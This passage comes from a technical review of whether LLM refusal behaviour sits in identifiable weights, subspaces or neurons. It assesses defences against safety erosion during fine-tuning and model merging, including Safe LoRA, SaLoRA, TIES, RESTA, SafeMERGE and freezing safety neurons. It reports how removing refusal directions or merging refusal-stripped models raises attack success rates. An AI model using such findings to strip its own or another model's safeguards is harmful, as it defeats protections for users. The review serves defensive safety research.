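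Results were similar for activations. Harmful and mathematical prompts used overlapping directions, and sometimes overlapped more with each other than two collections of harmful prompts did. The prompts can still be separable, because two groups of points can lie along the same line in different places. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) trained a linear classifier on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. The classifier separated harmful from harmless prompts with a score of 0.96 to 0.97 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Scores for base models without safety training were 0.91 to 0.94, so most of this distinction comes from pretraining.

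### Three defences that rely on a safety subspace

**Safe LoRA.** The method that Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Safe LoRA* works after fine-tuning. It takes V, the chat model's weights minus the base model's, as the source of safety directions and projects each LoRA update onto them:

P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

It does this only in layers where the projected update differs enough from the original. The reference model seems to matter little. *SafeMERGE* (2025), which uses such subspaces for merging, reports mostly identical projections for Qwen2 whether the reference is the base model or a safety-tuned one.

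Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples. Safe LoRA lowered the attack success rate from 45.5% to 8.8%, while the summary score fell only from 50.7% to 49.8%. But the method changed just 11% of the LoRA updates by projecting them, so most of what the model had learned about summaries would have survived even if those updates had been deleted.

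The method may come close to deleting the updates it is applied to. The main experiments replace P with VVᵀ / ‖V‖, which is faster to compute but is not a true projection. A projection multiplies each direction by 1 or 0, while this formula multiplies a direction of strength σ by σ² / ‖V‖. If V has two directions with strengths 3 and 1, the factors are 2.85 and 0.32; if V is ten times smaller, they are 0.285 and 0.032. In a matrix with 4,096 rows, the average factor is ‖V‖ / 4,096, which is very small unless V is very large. After training on harmful examples alone and projecting every layer, the model had the same ASR as the original (3.0%) and almost the same general score (6.34 against 6.31 out of 10), which is also what deleting the update would produce.

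With the exact formula, P leaves every update unchanged if V is square and has full rank. But Hsu and colleagues report that the exact formula also worked, with a harmfulness score of 1.18 out of 5, so V may have lacked full rank or the inversion may have lost numerical precision.

*SaLoRA* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2025) does nearly the reverse, keeping the update outside the safety subspace. It finds this subspace from activations rather than from a difference between weights, by running about 300 harmful prompts with safe answers through each weight matrix and taking the 32 strongest directions of the output. During fine-tuning, a fixed matrix removes those directions from what the LoRA update adds.

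After training on Alpaca with SaLoRA, 3.5% of Llama 2 7B Chat's answers to harmful requests were unsafe, compared with 23.7% for ordinary LoRA and 15.7% for Safe LoRA. SaLoRA was also more accurate than LoRA on common-sense questions (62.9% against 59.2%), but only when its starting values were calculated from the new task's data. Without those starting values it was less accurate than LoRA, which suggests that the projection interferes with useful learning.

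**AsFT.** During training, the method of Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AsFT*, adds a penalty to the loss:

loss = task loss + λ‖D − PD‖²

P again projects onto the difference between the chat and base models, so the penalty discourages movement in every other direction. With 10% harmful data in four tasks, the average share of unsafe answers from Llama 2 7B Chat fell from 35.5% to 6.9%, and the average task score rose from 63.1% to 65.6%.

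Yang, Zhang and colleagues found that harmful updates had a cosine of about 0.0006 with the alignment direction. They infer that harm lies mainly in the directions at right angles to it, which AsFT penalises. But nearly all updates are almost at right angles to one another in a space with billions of dimensions. A cosine of 0.0006 also means that less than a millionth of the update's squared length lies along the alignment direction, so by that measure AsFT penalises practically the whole update. This would also explain why penalising only the part along the alignment direction left the models unsafe, since that part was tiny.

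Direction does matter in a separate test, where the models stayed safe 13 to 67 times as far along the alignment direction as along a harmful one. This shows that the harmful direction is dangerous, but it doesn't show that every direction outside the alignment subspace is. Models tolerate moderate movement along random directions, which also lie outside that subspace.

### Do the projections find anything specific to safety?

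Safe LoRA, AsFT and SaLoRA all assume that a linear subspace can separate the part of an update that could weaken safety from the part that teaches the task. Ponkshe and colleagues' weight experiments challenge this assumption most directly for Safe LoRA and AsFT, which use the same kind of weight difference as those experiments. Their activation result raises a similar doubt about SaLoRA.

Later tests of the defences have had mixed results. *CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned two models on 19,000 harmless examples and 1,000 unsafe ones. The table gives attack success rate (ASR) and instruction-following accuracy, both in percent.

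| Method | Llama 3.2 3B, ASR | Llama 3.2 3B, accuracy | Gemma 3 4B, ASR | Gemma 3 4B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2.7 | 73.6 | 2.5 | 76.5 |
| LoRA | 60.6 | 83.0 | 48.9 | 84.4 |
| Safe LoRA | 62.1 | 80.9 | 4.0 | 85.1 |
| SaLoRA | 40.6 | 81.6 | 54.6 | 85.0 |
| CSULoRA | 1.7 | 79.2 | 1.4 | 85.8 |

Safe LoRA worked on one model and failed on the other. CSULoRA, the paper's own method, keeps the parts of an update that match the alignment update's main input and output directions. It shrinks the other parts, and shrinks larger ones more. CSULoRA restored safety in both models and kept most or all of the gain in accuracy. These results come from single runs, and shrinking the whole update by the same amount would be the natural comparison.

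Safe LoRA's effect on accuracy also varies. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues tested it on four models and four harmless tasks. For Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, the safest version lowered the rate of harmful answers from 6.9% to 2.5%, but it also lowered accuracy from 68.5% to 49.7%. Another version lowered the harmful rate to 3.2% with an accuracy of 67.8%. For Qwen3 4B, Safe LoRA improved both measures on the same task. Some of the safety figures are doubtful because the judge model often marked meaningless one-letter answers as unsafe.

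A repair can also work without a safety subspace. Lee and colleagues removed the two strongest directions of the harmful update itself, which restored refusals in four models after short fine-tunes of the attention weights. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, ordinary changes to the training weakened the repair, and an attacker who knew about it could defeat it. *Safety Anchor* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that blocking particular directions is not enough, because harmful gradients extend over far more directions than a low-rank constraint can cover. A constraint that holds at the start of training may also fail later as the model changes.

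*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) describes the goal of such defences as a constrained optimisation problem, in which the model must improve at a new task without changing its safe behaviour on harmful prompts. A projection that achieved this with little loss of accuracy would be evidence against the claim that projections can preserve safety only with a proportional loss of usefulness. Ponkshe and colleagues' results rule out a clean filter built from the main directions of a safety update, but a subspace built another way might work better.

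### What a linear comparison can miss

Ponkshe and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only linear subspaces. Their method could also overlook a sparse set of weights. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, 0.001% of the weights is 168 weights. If training changed each of them ten times as much as the other weights, they would still account for only 0.1% of the update's energy, too little to shape its main directions. The analysis could therefore miss a set as small as the one that Orgad and colleagues found behind harmful answers.

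Ponkshe and colleagues also tested full safety subspaces, without subtracting the mathematics directions, so a smaller subspace more specific to safety might remain. Wei and colleagues could weaken refusals selectively only after excluding the directions that ordinary answers use.

*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) concludes that safety training with LoRA builds a nearly separate safety subspace. The similarity between the LoRA update's main directions and those of the model's own weights was typically below 0.1, compared with above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. But a mathematics update made with LoRA might overlap as little with the model's main directions, and might even share its directions with the safety update.

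Sparse sets and projections also serve different purposes. Wei and colleagues and Orgad and colleagues deleted weights to learn what a finished model depends on, whereas a projection has to separate the harmful part of a new update from the rest. As the four-weight model showed, the weights a model depends on need not be the ones involved in the harmful part of an update.

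## Merging safety-trained models with specialist models

Developers often merge models by adding several task vectors to one starting model, with no further training. Merging a safety-trained model with a model specialized in mathematics or code seems like a natural test of overlap, because if safety and the skill depended on different weights, adding both task vectors should weaken neither.

The result can mislead in both directions. In the four-weight model, safety training changed b and c, and harmless fine-tuning changed only d. These two task vectors have no weight in common, yet adding both gives a × b = 2 and d = 3, so the merged model complies. Merging can also succeed when task vectors do overlap, simply because they are small. Song and Zheng give a standard bound on the loss L of an averaged model:

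L((θ₁ + θ₂)/2) − (L(θ₁) + L(θ₂))/2 ≤ (K/8) ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

K limits how quickly the gradient can change as the weights move. Models fine-tuned from one checkpoint usually stay close together, which keeps the right-hand side small whether or not fine-tuning changed the same weights in each.

### Three ways of adding task vectors

Task arithmetic, the simplest method, multiplies each task vector by a chosen number and adds the results to the base model:

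θ_merged = θ_base + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + …

With two models and both λs at 0.5, this is an ordinary average of their weights.

*TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways in which averaging loses information. One task may need a large change to a weight that the other task barely touched, so averaging dilutes the useful change. Or the two tasks may need to move the weight in opposite directions. The TIES method first keeps only the largest changes in each task vector. Across eleven tasks, keeping the largest 20% worked about as well as keeping the full vector. For each weight, TIES then adds up the remaining positive and negative changes separately and picks the sign with the larger total magnitude. Finally, it averages only the changes with that sign.

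In this invented example, TIES keeps the two largest changes in each task vector.

| Weight | Safety change | Mathematics change | Sum | After trimming | TIES result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 6 | −1 | 5 | 6 and 0 | 6 |
| w₂ | −4 | 3 | −1 | −4 and 3 | −4 |
| w₃ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 and 2 | 2 |
| w₄ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

The signs conflict at w₂, where the safety change is −4 and the mathematics change is +3. Their sum is −1, which is of little use to either task. TIES chooses the negative sign because 4 is larger than 3, so it keeps the full safety change and moves w₂ in the wrong direction for mathematics. If every mathematics change were five times larger, TIES would set w₂ to +15 and discard the safety change. Yadav and colleagues found sign conflicts even between models trained on the same task, so a conflict does not show that two tasks are opposed.

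DARE, from Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, drops changes at random. It sets each change Δ to zero with probability p and divides the survivors by 1 − p. The average change is then

(1 − p) × Δ/(1 − p) + p × 0 = Δ

so the output of each weight matrix stays the same on average. Removing 90% of the changes had little effect on models fine-tuned for instructions, mathematics or code, and the largest models tolerated the loss of 99%. DARE works only when the changes are small. Ordinary fine-tuning usually moves a weight by less than 0.002, but the method failed on models with changes of around 0.03.

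Suppose two copies of one fine-tuned model each keep a random 10% of its changes, chosen independently. Given this result, the copies should behave almost alike, even though the expected overlap (IoU) between their sets of changed weights is only 0.053. A low overlap is therefore weak evidence that two sets of changes do different things.

### Refusal merged with harm classification

In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) merged two safety-trained versions of Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model. One learned to refuse harmful requests, including disguised ones, from about 262,000 examples. The other learned to rate the harm of medical prompts on a four-level scale from about 9,000 examples. The table gives percentages for the two models and for merges that weighted them equally. DARE-TIES drops parameter changes at random, then chooses a sign for each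 parameter.

| Model | Harm level correct | Disguised harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.3 | 28.7 | 92.9 |
| Harm classifier | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Refusal model | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 |
| Average of the two | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| TIES | 0.6 | 82.2 | 74.3 |
| DARE-TIES | 0.8 | 85.3 | 72.9 |

Refusal survived every merge, but classification was largely destroyed. The two task vectors were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine of 0.011, so by that measure the merge should have been easy. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) reports that task arithmetic performs well for unrelated tasks, and notes that the original experiments mostly covered nearly orthogonal ones.

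Choudhary and colleagues attribute the result to the difference in size between the two vectors. The refusal vector was four to five times larger than the classification vector in every layer, and its sign prevailed in 73.5% of conflicts. Even almost orthogonal vectors can therefore interfere when one is much larger than the other.

Vector size explains the TIES result better than it explains the result of plain averaging. Averaging halves both vectors regardless of their size, and half of the classification vector may be too little for the model to classify anything, even without the refusal vector. Averaging the classifier with the original model would test this.

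Choudhary and colleagues also retrained the refusal model on 9,000 examples to narrow the gap in vector size. Accuracy on harm levels was still only 10.5% with averaging and 0.4% with TIES. It rose to 20.0% with DARE-TIES, but refusals fell to 29.2%. Vector size therefore influences which behaviour survives, but narrowing the gap did not make classification accurate. The smaller dataset also produced a weaker refusal model, which refused 77.0% of disguised requests. They acknowledge that only a merge with rescaled vectors could separate the effect of this weaker training from the effect of size.

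A simpler reason for the conflict may be that the two models learned to give different answers to the same kind of prompt. Guessing among four levels would be right about 25% of the time, so an accuracy below 13% suggests the merged models often gave no level at all. A model that refuses a harmful prompt can't also rate it. The classifier alone had the reverse problem. It refused only 0.8% of harmful requests, probably because it answered them with a rating. The merged models may still recognise degrees of harm internally, as Orgad and colleagues' models did after losing their harm sets. A simple classifier trained on the merged models' activations could test this.

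Choudhary and colleagues also searched for the attention heads that each model needs. The classifier needed 76 of the 104 heads and the refusal model 63, with 46 in common. The researchers describe the sets as overlapping yet somewhat distinct, but two random sets of these sizes would also share about 46 heads on average (76 × 63 / 104). A second search on the same classifier found 62 necessary heads instead of 76, so the search was unstable. These sets provide no evidence that the two behaviours share more or fewer heads than expected by chance.

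### Adding a skill to a safety-trained model

A more common kind of merge adds a skill to a model that is already safety-trained. In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) made 120 merges from three safety-trained models, using four merging methods and five values of λ. Half added a mathematics skill, and the other half added a model that others had modified to remove its refusals.

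Merging in the mathematics skill lowered the attack success rate (ASR) of two models and raised that of a third. On HarmBench's 400 requests, the ASR of Qwen2.5 7B fell from 19.5% to between 8.3 and 18.0%, and that of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 17.0% to between 6.0 and 8.3%. Mistral 7B was much less safe to begin with, and its ASR rose from 48.3% to between 50.0 and 66.5%. The task vectors came from the same mathematics data, so the data alone cannot determine how a merge affects safety.

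Ma, Shi and colleagues regard the apparent gain in Qwen and Llama as largely a scoring artefact, with the skill changing how often the two judge models raised false alarms more than it changed the safety of Qwen and Llama. Most of the gain came from requests for copyrighted text. In a sample of these, the judges marked about a fifth of the answers as harmful, while HarmBench's official check for word-for-word copying flagged none.

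The choice of merging method hardly mattered, with results within 3.5 points of one another. Ma, Shi and colleagues conclude that the effect comes from the task vector, not the algorithm. But each merge added only one task vector, so TIES had no sign conflicts to resolve. This makes the experiments closer to ordinary fine-tuning than to Choudhary and colleagues' merge of two competing vectors.

Low ASR on plain requests was also a poor predictor of safety under deliberate attack. Qwen and Llama merges looked equally safe on plain requests, but attacks succeeded far more often against the Qwen merges. The original Qwen model was at least as vulnerable, so the merges had inherited the weakness.

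### Erosion outside the safety subspace

Ma, Shi and colleagues then asked whether they could detect a dangerous task vector before merging it. For each starting model, they took a public version without refusals, subtracted its weights from the original's, and used the main output directions of the difference as a safety subspace. This is a narrower target than the one Ponkshe and colleagues tested, which included everything chat training had changed. Removing the strongest direction from Qwen's own weights raised its ASR from 20% to 64% but lowered its GSM8K and MMLU scores by only about a point each, so its refusals depend on that direction far more than its math and general knowledge do.

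Measured by energy, the task vectors for mathematics, code, medicine, finance and law overlapped with the safety subspace no more than a random update would. About 0.001 of their energy lay inside it. The main experiments used eight directions, and eight random directions in a matrix with 4,096 output dimensions would capture 0.002 of the energy.

Yet safety can erode without such overlap. The next table shows the results of merging different models into Qwen, with and without first removing the part of each task vector that lay in the safety subspace. Qwen's own ASR was about 20%.

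| Model merged into Qwen | Energy in the safety subspace | ASR after merging (%) | ASR with that part removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals removed, same method as the subspace | 0.99 | 46 | 18 |
| Refusals removed, another method | 0.32 | 62 | 42 |
| Trained on everyday instructions (Alpaca) | 0.034 | 28 | 29 |
| Trained not to refuse | 0.001 | 47 | 45 |
| Trained on code | 0.001 | 24 | not tested |

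The projection fully reversed the rise in ASR in the first row and partly reversed it in the second. It had almost no effect on the other two models that raised ASR, because nearly all of their parameter changes were outside the subspace. The model that was trained not to refuse requests had as little overlap with the subspace as the code model, yet merging it more than doubled Qwen's ASR.

Ma, Shi and colleagues found the same pattern in a wider survey of six public versions of Qwen whose makers had tried to remove refusals. Five complied with 42 to 68% of the harmful requests, and their overlaps with the subspace ranged from 0.001 to 0.99. A high overlap is therefore a warning sign, but a low one doesn't show that a model is safe. Changes outside the subspace can also end refusals, as raising d did in the four-weight model.

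### Can task vectors predict interference?

Merging studies usually infer interference from lower test scores. Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, measured it directly. They took the scores that a model gives to each possible next token, called logits, and predicted the merged model's logits by adding the separate effects of tasks A and B:

ℓ_predicted = ℓ_A + ℓ_B − ℓ_base

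They turned both sets of logits into probabilities and measured how far the merged model's actual probabilities were from the predicted ones. They then divided this distance by the merged model's distance from the base model. A ratio of zero means the two task vectors have exactly additive effects.

All the task vectors were also rescaled to the same length, so differences in their length cannot explain these results for Qwen2.5 1.5B. The ratios are percentages.

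| Prompts | Code and mathematics merged | Code and safety merged |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 2.5 | 8.5 |
| General instructions | 1.7 | 9.3 |
| Safety | 4.2 | 6.2 |
| Mathematics | 2.9 | 3.0 |

Safety vectors interfered with code vectors more than mathematics vectors did, but this difference disappeared on mathematics prompts. A single overlap figure for each pair of task vectors could not show this, because the vectors don't change with the prompts. A random vector of the same length interfered with the code vectors by at most 0.5%. Two code vectors trained with different seeds interfered by 9.3% on code prompts, the most of any pair in that comparison. The 9.3% figure is hard to interpret because adding two similar vectors also pushes the model about twice as far in one direction.

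The interference also depended on the prompt format. On a public set of code prompts, code and safety interfered 6.9 points more than code and mathematics. The difference shrank to 0.3 points when the researchers put the same prompts into the template they had used in training, and grew to 12.5 points in a chat template they had not used. Developers who test a merged model only in its training format could miss most of the interference.

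Zhu, Li and Cai calculated cosines, rates of sign conflict and subspace overlaps from the models' weights, but these static measures did not predict interference for pairs of tasks held out of the analysis. A rough rule based on the kind of task did better. Before training models for summarisation and translation, they predicted that both tasks would interfere more with safety or general instructions than with mathematics. All eight comparisons matched the prediction, though the design was so small that even a perfect result has a p-value of 0.083.

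None of these experiments measured whether the merged models complied with harmful requests, and more interference does not necessarily make a model worse. In *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, Zhu (2026) removed the non-additive part of the activations from merged models whose performance had collapsed, but this recovered none of the lost performance. The merging method that best preserved behaviour in these models also had the most measured interference. Zhu attributes the collapse to the separate task updates rather than to their combination. If the same holds for Choudhary and colleagues' merges, the halved classification vector is as plausible a cause of any lost performance as the large refusal vector.

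### Merging methods that protect safety

RESTA, SafeMERGE and LED-Merging all try to keep a merged or fine-tuned model safe, but they rest on different assumptions about overlap.

RESTA assumes that fine-tuning on any task erodes safety along one shared direction. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, write the fine-tuned model as

θ_tuned = θ_safe + δ_task − λδ_safe

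where δ_safe is the difference between the safe model and a copy deliberately trained to comply with harmful requests. Adding γδ_safe should cancel some or all of the loss. They used one safety vector for each type of fine-tuning (LoRA or full) on Llama 2 7B Chat models that had learned Chinese, Hindi or English instructions, code or mathematics. The average share of unsafe answers fell from 18.6% to 5.1% after LoRA and from 9.2% to 1.5% after full fine-tuning, at a small cost in task performance.

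The vector also worked across languages. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the Chinese and English LoRA models on the same harmful questions in three languages. RESTA reversed about 63% of the added harm on the English questions, 60% on the Vietnamese and 44% on the Chinese.

This success does not confirm the assumption behind the method, because a safety vector can compensate for damage in other weights. In the four-weight model, harmless fine-tuning moves only d, but adding the safety vector a second time raises a × b to 4 and restores refusal.

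*SafeMERGE* assumes that only certain layers are damaged. It finds them much as Safe LoRA does, by measuring the angle between each layer's update and that update's projection. In those layers, Safe LoRA keeps only the projection, while SafeMERGE blends the update with one from a model trained on safe answers. The other layers keep their fine-tuned weights. Results for Llama 3.1 8B after training on GSM8K show how SafeMERGE compares with the other repairs.

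| Method | GSM8K accuracy (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 73.8 | 11.3 |
| Fine-tuned | 78.2 | 28.3 |
| RESTA | 74.2 | 11.9 |
| Safe LoRA | 77.9 | 15.1 |
| SafeMERGE | 78.5 | 8.8 |

RESTA lost nearly all of the gain in mathematics here, while SafeMERGE kept it. SafeMERGE also made the model safer than it was before fine-tuning, and the added safety presumably came from the extra model trained on safe answers. When the researchers chose layers by the distance between an update and its projection instead of the angle between them, accuracy fell to 42.1% and harmful answers fell only to 17.4%. This shows that the choice of layers matters, but blending the same number of randomly chosen layers would better test whether the method finds the damaged ones.

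*LED-Merging* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) most directly assumes that safety and skills conflict because they use the same weights. It scores weights with SNIP in both the base model and each fine-tuned model, and keeps those that rank highly in both. It then discards every weight selected for more than one task and merges the remaining changes.

One experiment merged a safety-trained Llama 3 8B model, which had an attack success rate (ASR) of 21.5%, with a mathematics model, which had an ASR of 42.0%. LED-Merging gave an ASR of 21.0%, compared with 26.5% for task arithmetic and 35.8% for TIES. But its accuracy on GSM8K was only 49.9%, compared with 81.1% for the safety-trained model and 79.0% for the mathematics model. That is 63% of the mathematics model's score, far below the 95% of utility that the paper's summary reports. Task arithmetic and TIES also scored much lower than the original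 models, at 54.6% and 55.4%. LED-Merging did better with a code model, giving an ASR of 14.8% and scoring higher than the code model on one of two programming tests.

Discarding the shared weights may have contributed to the loss in mathematics. Wei and colleagues found that many of the weights that matter most for safety also matter for ordinary answers. Merging the same models again, but keeping the shared weights and discarding an equal number of unshared ones, would show whether the separation protects safety or whether safety improves only because the merge makes fewer changes.

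## Freezing the safety weights during fine-tuning

If refusals depend on a known set of weights, a developer could try to preserve the refusals by freezing those weights during fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B Chat. They froze the weights with the highest SNIP scores on refusals, fine-tuned the model on harmless Alpaca examples, and measured its ASR on plain requests from AdvBench.

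| Weights frozen (%) | ASR after 10 examples (%) | After 50 examples | After 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53 | 91 | 94 |
| 9.6 | 52 | 92 | 94 |
| 19.2 | 40 | 91 | 94 |
| 28.8 | 38 | 91 | 94 |
| 48.1 | 34 | 91 | 94 |
| 67.3 | 23 | 85 | 89 |

Freezing two thirds of the model more than halved the ASR after 10 examples, but lowered it by only five points after 100.

The percentages in the first column equal 10, 20, 30, 50 and 70% of the weights in the matrices that Wei and colleagues scored, so they froze the full safety set without subtracting the utility set. The largest frozen set must contain most of the weights that matter for refusals, as measured by SNIP score. Freezing it still left about 2.2 billion weights free to change, including any with small values but steep gradients, which get low SNIP scores.

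The benefit after 10 examples may have little to do with safety weights. Freezing any two thirds of a model should slow its learning, and Wei and colleagues did not freeze random weights for comparison. The results after 100 examples could instead understate the benefit, because ASR is so close to its maximum that a freeze that only delayed the damage would look useless.

### Experiments in which freezing helped

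Li and Kim (2024) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*. They argue that safety training mainly teaches a model to choose between fulfilling and refusing a request, and that a few neurons should be enough for this. They scored each neuron separately for refusals and for ordinary answers, multiplying how much its activation varies across prompts by the squared size of its outgoing weights. They then sorted the neurons into four groups.

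In Llama 2 7B, 1.3% of the neurons mattered mainly for safety, 13.3% mainly for ordinary tasks and 14.8% for neither. The remaining 71% were shared neurons, which served both purposes. Removing the 1.3% raised ASR from 18% to 84% when the model had no system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's request), but average accuracy on six general tests fell only from 58.3% to 56.9%.

Li and Kim then fine-tuned three models on Alpaca, Dolly (another collection of everyday instructions) or the mathematics problems in GSM8K. The smaller of two freezes covered the safety neurons and the highest-ranked shared neurons, together 7 to 8% of the model. The larger one covered all the safety and shared neurons, about 72% of Llama 2 and 85 to 87% of the others. The table shows the percentage of answers to HEx-PHI's harmful requests that Llama Guard judged unsafe.

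| Model | Training data | Before training | Nothing frozen | Smaller freeze | Larger freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Alpaca | 2.4 | 18.4 | 12.1 | 7.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | Dolly | 2.4 | 25.0 | 15.0 | 13.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | GSM8K | 2.4 | 17.9 | 11.5 | 9.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | Alpaca | 5.8 | 33.9 | 30.7 | 30.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | Dolly | 5.8 | 60.0 | 51.8 | 42.1 |
| Mistral 7B | Alpaca | 45.5 | 80.0 | 70.0 | 67.8 |
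| Mistral 7B | GSM8K | 45.5 | 93.9 | 89.4 | 80.3 |

Freezing helped in every row but never prevented more than two thirds of the rise. The smaller freeze prevented 39 to 44% of it in Llama 2, 11 to 15% in Llama 3 and 9 to 29% in Mistral. Li and Kim attribute Mistral's weak results to its poor safety before fine-tuning. That can't explain the weak results for Llama 3, which started almost as safe as Llama 2.

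The benefit was larger under deliberate attack. One attack, PAIR, uses another language model to keep rewriting a request until it succeeds. Its success rate against Llama 2 was 12.3% before training on Alpaca, 22.3% afterwards with nothing frozen and 14.5% with the smaller freeze.

Li and Kim found the neurons with AdvBench and tested the protection on HEx-PHI, so it also carried over to a different collection of requests. This is modest evidence that a set found in one domain can protect safety in another. Neither Li and Kim nor Wei and colleagues froze a set found with one type of harm and tested the model on other types.

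Training length complicates these results. Li and Kim trained the frozen models for twice as many epochs (passes through the data) so that their final training loss would be at least as low as the unfrozen models', a sensible way to make sure they had learned as much. But Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that harmful answers generally increased during the first epoch or two of harmless fine-tuning and became less common later. The extra epochs might therefore account for some of the benefit, and training an unfrozen model for the same number of epochs would show how much. Li and Kim also mention training for one epoch with the larger freeze before applying the smaller one, so the smaller freeze may not be the only cause of the results reported for it.

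Li and Kim report that freezing did not harm the models' usefulness, but their ten general tests could hardly have detected a failure to learn. Llama 2 scored 46.4% on MMLU before training on Alpaca, 46.8% after ordinary training and 47.9% after training with frozen neurons, so a model that had learned nothing from Alpaca would have done about as well. Training loss with frozen neurons matched that of ordinary training, which is better evidence that the frozen models learned the new material.

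They think safety erodes because fine-tuning converts safety neurons to other uses. When they scored Llama 2 again after training it on Dolly, more than 65% of its safety neurons had moved to another group. But they did not score the unchanged model again with different prompts, and the ten-dataset comparison showed that changing the prompts alone can considerably change the list of safety neurons.

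### Freezing sets found by other methods

Li and Kim also froze the neurons that Zhao and colleagues' method identifies, except those that matter for ordinary Wikipedia text. After training on GSM8K, Llama 2 gave unsafe answers to 15.8% of HEx-PHI's 330 requests with 0.4% of the model frozen, and to 12.4% with 6.3% frozen. When they instead froze a similar number of the neurons Li and Kim identified themselves, the rate was 11.5%, three fewer unsafe answers than at 12.4%. After training on Alpaca, the corresponding difference was one answer.

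Two very different ways of choosing neurons gave nearly the same protection on this test. Both may have selected neurons that matter, or freezing almost any 7% of the model might work just as well. Li and Kim did not test freezing random neurons.

Li and Kim also tested SafeLayer with its recommended setting for Llama 2, which freezes layers 6 to 14, about 28% of the model. After training on GSM8K, the unsafe share was 11.8%, compared with 10.3% when they froze the same share of the model using their own ranking. Li, Su and colleagues, who ran the ten-dataset comparison, could not reproduce the step that sets SafeLayer's boundaries. Freezing these layers may still help even if the boundaries are arbitrary. Freezing nine other consecutive layers would show whether it matters which block is frozen.

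In their main experiment, Zhao and colleagues strengthened selected safety neurons before training on GSM8K, by training only those neurons on refusals. One version strengthened all the safety neurons, and the other only those that did not also matter for Wikipedia text. They expected mathematics training to disturb the second group less. Later papers often describe their defence as freezing, which is not the method they used in this experiment.

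| Model | Measure (%) | Before GSM8K training | Ordinary training | All safety neurons strengthened first | Only separate neurons strengthened first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | ASR | 0 | 41 | 38 | 26 |
| Llama 2 7B | GSM8K accuracy | 16.8 | 26.5 | 27.2 | 26.2 |
| Mistral 7B | ASR | 36 | 79 | 72 | 41 |
| Mistral 7B | GSM8K accuracy | 43.7 | 63.4 | 61.8 | 63.2 |

Strengthening only the separate neurons worked much better, with almost no loss of mathematics performance. Extra refusal training alone doesn't explain this. In an earlier test, strengthening all of Mistral's safety neurons had lowered its ASR to zero, but it rose to 72% after mathematics training. Zhao and colleagues did not report how far the separate neurons moved during that training, so their explanation remains a hypothesis.

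### Why the results disagree

The next table compares the designs. Poppi and colleagues' experiment, described below, used a different kind of safety test.

| Study | Frozen unit | Share of model | Model | Training data | Training length | Safety test, unfrozen → frozen | Task gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Single weights | 67% | Llama 2 7B | Alpaca | 10 examples | AdvBench, 53% → 23% | None given |
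| Wei and colleagues | Single weights | 67% | Llama 2 7B | Alpaca | 100 examples | AdvBench, 94% → 89% | None given |
| Li and Kim | Neurons | 7% | Llama 2 7B | Alpaca | Whole collection, epochs doubled for the frozen run | AdvBench, 5.3% → 3.0% | Training loss matched |
| Li and Kim, testing SafeLayer | Nine layers | 28% | Llama 2 7B | GSM8K | Whole training set | HEx-PHI, 17.9% → 11.8% | None given |
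| Poppi and colleagues | Single weights | 9% | Qwen2 7B | Harmful answers | Short | MultiJail, after copying weights, 31.7% → 30.5% | None given |
| Zhao and colleagues | None (neurons strengthened first) | Not applicable | Llama 2 7B | GSM8K | Whole training set | Harmful requests, 41% → 26% | 9.7 → 9.4 points |

Freezing had far more damage to prevent in Wei and colleagues' study than in Li and Kim's. Both studies trained Llama 2 7B on Alpaca and counted an attack as successful if the answer to an AdvBench request lacked refusal phrases. With nothing frozen, ASR reached 94% after 100 examples in Wei and colleagues' study, but only 5.3% after all 52,000 in Li and Kim's. Their training or testing settings must have been very different. Comparing the two studies doesn't support Li and Kim's claim that their method is far more robust, which they base on Wei and colleagues' freeze failing after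 50 examples. Even with nothing frozen, Li and Kim's model was much safer than Wei and colleagues' frozen one.

It may also matter whether researchers freeze individual weights or whole neurons. Wei and colleagues froze the highest-scoring weights in each row. Even when they froze 70% of a row with 4,096 weights, about 1,200 could still change, enough for the neuron to learn a new response. Li and Kim froze whole rows and columns, which fixes how a neuron responds to a given input, and concluded that the neuron is the basic unit of safety in a language model. Researchers could test whether this difference matters by freezing equal numbers of weights as scattered entries and as whole neurons in otherwise identical training runs.

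### Three ways a frozen set can fail

Suppose a model refuses a request whenever w × h is greater than t. Here h is the strength of an internal signal that the request is harmful, w is the weight that turns this signal into a refusal, and t is the strength of the model's tendency to answer. Before fine-tuning, w is 2 and both h and t are 1, so w × h is 2, which is greater than t, and the model refuses.

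| Failure | Frozen | w | h | t | Refusal score, w × h | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong set | A weight other than w | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | Complies |
| Another route | w | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | Complies |
| Changed input | w | 2 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.6 | Complies |

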